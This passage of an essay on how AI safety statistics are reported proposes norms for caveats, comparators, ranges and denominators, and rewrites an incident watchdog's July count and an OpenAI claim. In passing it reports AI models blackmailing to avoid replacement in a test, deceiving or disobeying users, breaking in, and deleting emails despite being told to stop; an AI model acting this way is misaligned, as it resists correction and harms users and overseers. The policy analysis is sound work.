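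The label identifying a test as constructed (norm 5) should be in the same sentence as the result, where an editor can't easily cut it: "In a fictional scenario that left it few other ways to avoid being replaced, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs." The trial of caveats in press releases was too weak to show whether this works.

Comparators (norm 6) are often vague in reports on AI models. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on reports that claim a model scored "above human average" but don't clearly define the people's expertise. Readers can assess a more specific claim, such as the hypothetical "above the average of 20 biologists who could search the web".

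Using the same comparator every time is also important. Someone free to choose June or late winter as the baseline for the Observatory's July figure could report either a near-doubling or no change.

A range (norm 7) prevents false precision. IT之家 reported that incidents rose by 93.67% from June to July, but its headline swapped two digits and gave 93.76%. If incidents happened independently, chance alone would leave the underlying rise uncertain, from about 60% to 135%. "Nearly doubled" is therefore a better description than either percentage. The range leaves out scoring errors and changes in people's willingness to post, so a report that gives it should mention both. In experiments, a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly.

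Norm 8 matters because a total can combine trivial and disastrous events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The agent that took someone's place in a gym class would rate low on both. Writers should explain any severity scale they use. IST placed the summer's break-ins at "Level 2" of its own scale, but that means little to a legislator who doesn't know the other levels.

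When a method changes (norm 9), readers need to know the date and the likely effect, as in "Counts from June 2025 leave out some minor crashes that earlier counts included." The same applies when companies change their safety commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies' commitments on managing catastrophic risk appeared to have weakened between versions. Without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had lowered its standards or adapted them for good reason.

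Corrections (norm 10) work better when they explain where the wrong figure came from, and they should reach the outlets that repeated it. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026) gave July's total as more than 330 and credited the study to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the former name of the body that funds the Observatory. The paper got the story from the Russian news agency TASS, which got it from The Guardian. Someone in that chain probably attached the figure for the 30 days to 7 August (338) to July. A useful correction would say, "The figure of more than 330 was for the 30 days to 7 August. The July total was 306."

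### Rewriting a watchdog's figure

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) has an accurate headline and mentions that the data come from user reports on X. It gives no exposure figure and no earlier month than June. A short news item could include both points:

> **Reports of AI disobeying users return to winter level**
>
> The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects posts on X about AI systems that deceive or disobey their users, recorded 306 incidents in July. That was up from 158 in June, but about the same number per day as in February and March. Most did no major harm. Nobody knows how much people used AI agents in those months, so we cannot tell from the count whether the systems have become more likely to misbehave.

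A legislator who may have to question the Observatory or an AI company needs a little more detail:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the Observatory count? | Events that people posted about on X, with evidence of scheming or related behaviour |
| How many were there? | 306 in July, 158 in June and 319 from 9 February to 12 March |
| Out of how many tasks? | Unknown |
| How serious were they? | Most did no major harm, but a growing share involved more serious deception or misalignment |
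| How certain is the trend? | Chance could move July's count by about 35 either way; changes in use, posting or method could move it further |

The news item leaves out the 30-day record because it barely exceeded the previous peak.

### Rewriting a laboratory's claim

OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that an update had reduced undesired replies by "65-80%" is harder to rewrite because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for everyday use. But it did publish before-and-after rates for a test, so a journalist could lead with those:

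> **ChatGPT does better in OpenAI's test of conversations about suicide**
>
> In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 9% of replies from an updated version of ChatGPT broke OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 23% from the previous version. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, and software graded the replies. The company estimates that such replies fell by 65% in everyday use, but has not said how common they were before.

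The table for a legislator would look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What counted as a failure? | A reply that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines, whether or not it was dangerous |
| How often did it happen in the test? | 23 in 100 before the update and 9 in 100 after it, in conversations chosen to be difficult |
| How often does it happen in everyday use? | Unknown; OpenAI estimates 65% less often than in August 2025 |
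| Who judged the replies? | Software in the test; not stated for everyday use |
| How certain is the test result? | Chance could move the 9% by about 2 points either way; errors by the software could move it further |

OpenAI would have lost little by announcing its result this way. A fall from 23% to 9% is a 61% relative reduction, almost as large as the 65% it advertised. Giving both rates also lets readers see how much room for improvement remains.

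### Objections

Small absolute figures may lead people to ignore a growing risk, since even a very low failure rate produces many failures when use grows fast enough. Reports should therefore give the failure rate, the expected total number of failures, and how fast use is growing.

An average can also falsely reassure people whose risk is far above it. The Science Media Centre gives the example of Angelina Jolie's gene variant, which it says gives women an 85% lifetime risk of breast cancer but is carried by only about 1% of them. The average risk for all women would be of little use to a carrier. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of agents every night needs a figure based on its own usage rather than the average customer's.

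The objection is stronger for catastrophes. Patients were much less willing to take a medicine when they saw its benefit in absolute terms, and officials might be less willing to pay for a safeguard when they see that the disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000. That could be a serious mistake if the disaster would kill millions. Stating the severity separately helps, but no experiment has shown that it fully offsets the effect of the small number. If the disaster has never happened, writers should also say that the probability is somebody's judgment.

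Press officers who use careful figures will probably lose little coverage, though the evidence is mixed. Caveats did not significantly reduce coverage in the press-release trial, and the BBC's readers found absolute figures just as interesting. However, some editors would drop the rewritten July item, and reasonably so, because a return to the level of late winter is less newsworthy than a near-doubling. A watchdog that wants coverage could lead with a well-documented case instead, such as the agent that kept deleting emails while its user told it to stop.

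STREAM (McCaslin et al.) calls for an example question and answer, which could help attackers if the test is about biological weapons. It recommends that developers leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. Most of what the ten norms require is much less sensitive. Knowing that a test had 200 questions and that the model failed 12 of them would rarely help anyone build a weapon, though the result could reveal which model is most useful for building one.

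A harder problem is that laboratories can choose whichever denominator makes them look best. Santoro describes three possible denominators for harm from AI in hospitals. Suppose 10 patients come to harm in 1,000 hospital stays that involve AI. During those stays, clinicians make 5,000 decisions with advice from AI, and the AI produces 200,000 outputs, many of which nobody reads. The rate of harm is then

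- 1% of stays,
- 0.2% of AI-assisted decisions, or
- 0.005% of outputs.

A hospital could publish the first figure and the software's maker could publish the last, and both would be correct. None of the figures shows that AI caused the harm, because showing that would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

Two rules would limit the abuse of denominators, though no rule can determine the right denominator for every purpose. Companies should choose the denominator before they see the results, and they should publish the raw counts so that others can calculate different rates. Anthropic did the second when it published the sizes of both its searches for break-ins by Claude.

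Companies also have reason to fear that anything they disclose will be used in a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the state says the company admitted. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable. A worker who might be fined for an incident is less likely to report it voluntarily.

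Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI regulator could similarly collect confidential reports and publish only the totals, leaving serious cases to courts and investigators.

Reporting can be nearly complete in aviation. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the administration's reporting systems. But a company that reports a break-in by its AI agents may be admitting a mistake, unlike a pilot who reports hitting a goose. Customers also couldn't learn from confidential totals which company had the most incidents. Companies that stay silent can still be sued, and California's accusations against OpenAI include withholding details.

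Finally, companies may regard exposure figures as commercial secrets. Publishing a rate instead doesn't keep the exposure figure secret if the number of failures is also public. If the maker of the invented office assistant reported 30 failures and a rate of 10 per 10,000 tasks, a competitor could work out that the assistant had handled 30,000 tasks.

Pooling the data would protect companies better. Several could give their task counts to a trusted body, which would publish only the growth in the total. If agents had carried out 1.4 times as many tasks in July as in June, the Observatory's count per task would have risen by about 38%. If they had carried out 2.5 times as many, it would have fallen by about 23%. The public would have learned far more from either figure than from the near-doubling, provided the companies' data covered most of the agents people were posting about.

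National statistics offices already handle company data this way, and the British Code requires them to protect businesses' confidential information. Pooling would work less well in a market with only two or three large companies, because each could subtract its own figures from the total to estimate those of its rivals.

### What could enforce the norms

Voluntary commitments have produced little precision so far. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The scores cover only what companies promised in writing, and the frameworks are more about managing risk than reporting statistics. But Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of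 the frameworks, and such wording would make a reporting norm equally hard to enforce.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to report "serious incidents". Santoro expected its incident-reporting provisions to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Many of the reports may therefore arrive later than he expected. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

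The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the Observatory's incidents would probably not qualify. Santoro also warns that no current reporting scheme has solved the missing denominator problem. Regulators could improve the data considerably by asking for exposure figures on the same form.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. This ban is probably the closest thing to a legal standard for AI safety statistics. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note it is unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. A true but uninformative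 claim such as "65% fewer" would probably be legal, especially if it was about everyday harm rather than catastrophe.

Outside assessors with access to a company's internal records could check figures that the public can't. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors could confirm that a denominator is correct without revealing it. They would be even more useful if companies had to let them comment on the figures in press releases, where many readers' misunderstandings begin.

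A statistics regulator could do this more publicly. The Office for Statistics Regulation is independent of ministers and openly criticises misuse of statistics. It could criticise a British minister who cited the July near-doubling as proof that AI had become less obedient, because the Code's standards cover ministers' public statements. It has no similar authority over a laboratory's blog post. Governments could extend its authority, or make following the Code a condition of public contracts and research grants. That condition would also apply to watchdogs that depend on public money.

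Even without a new law, an editor who receives a claim of "65% fewer" can ask the company for the starting rate and, if it refuses, report the refusal in the same sentence as the claim. If enough outlets did this, companies would have a reason to include the rate in their press releases.
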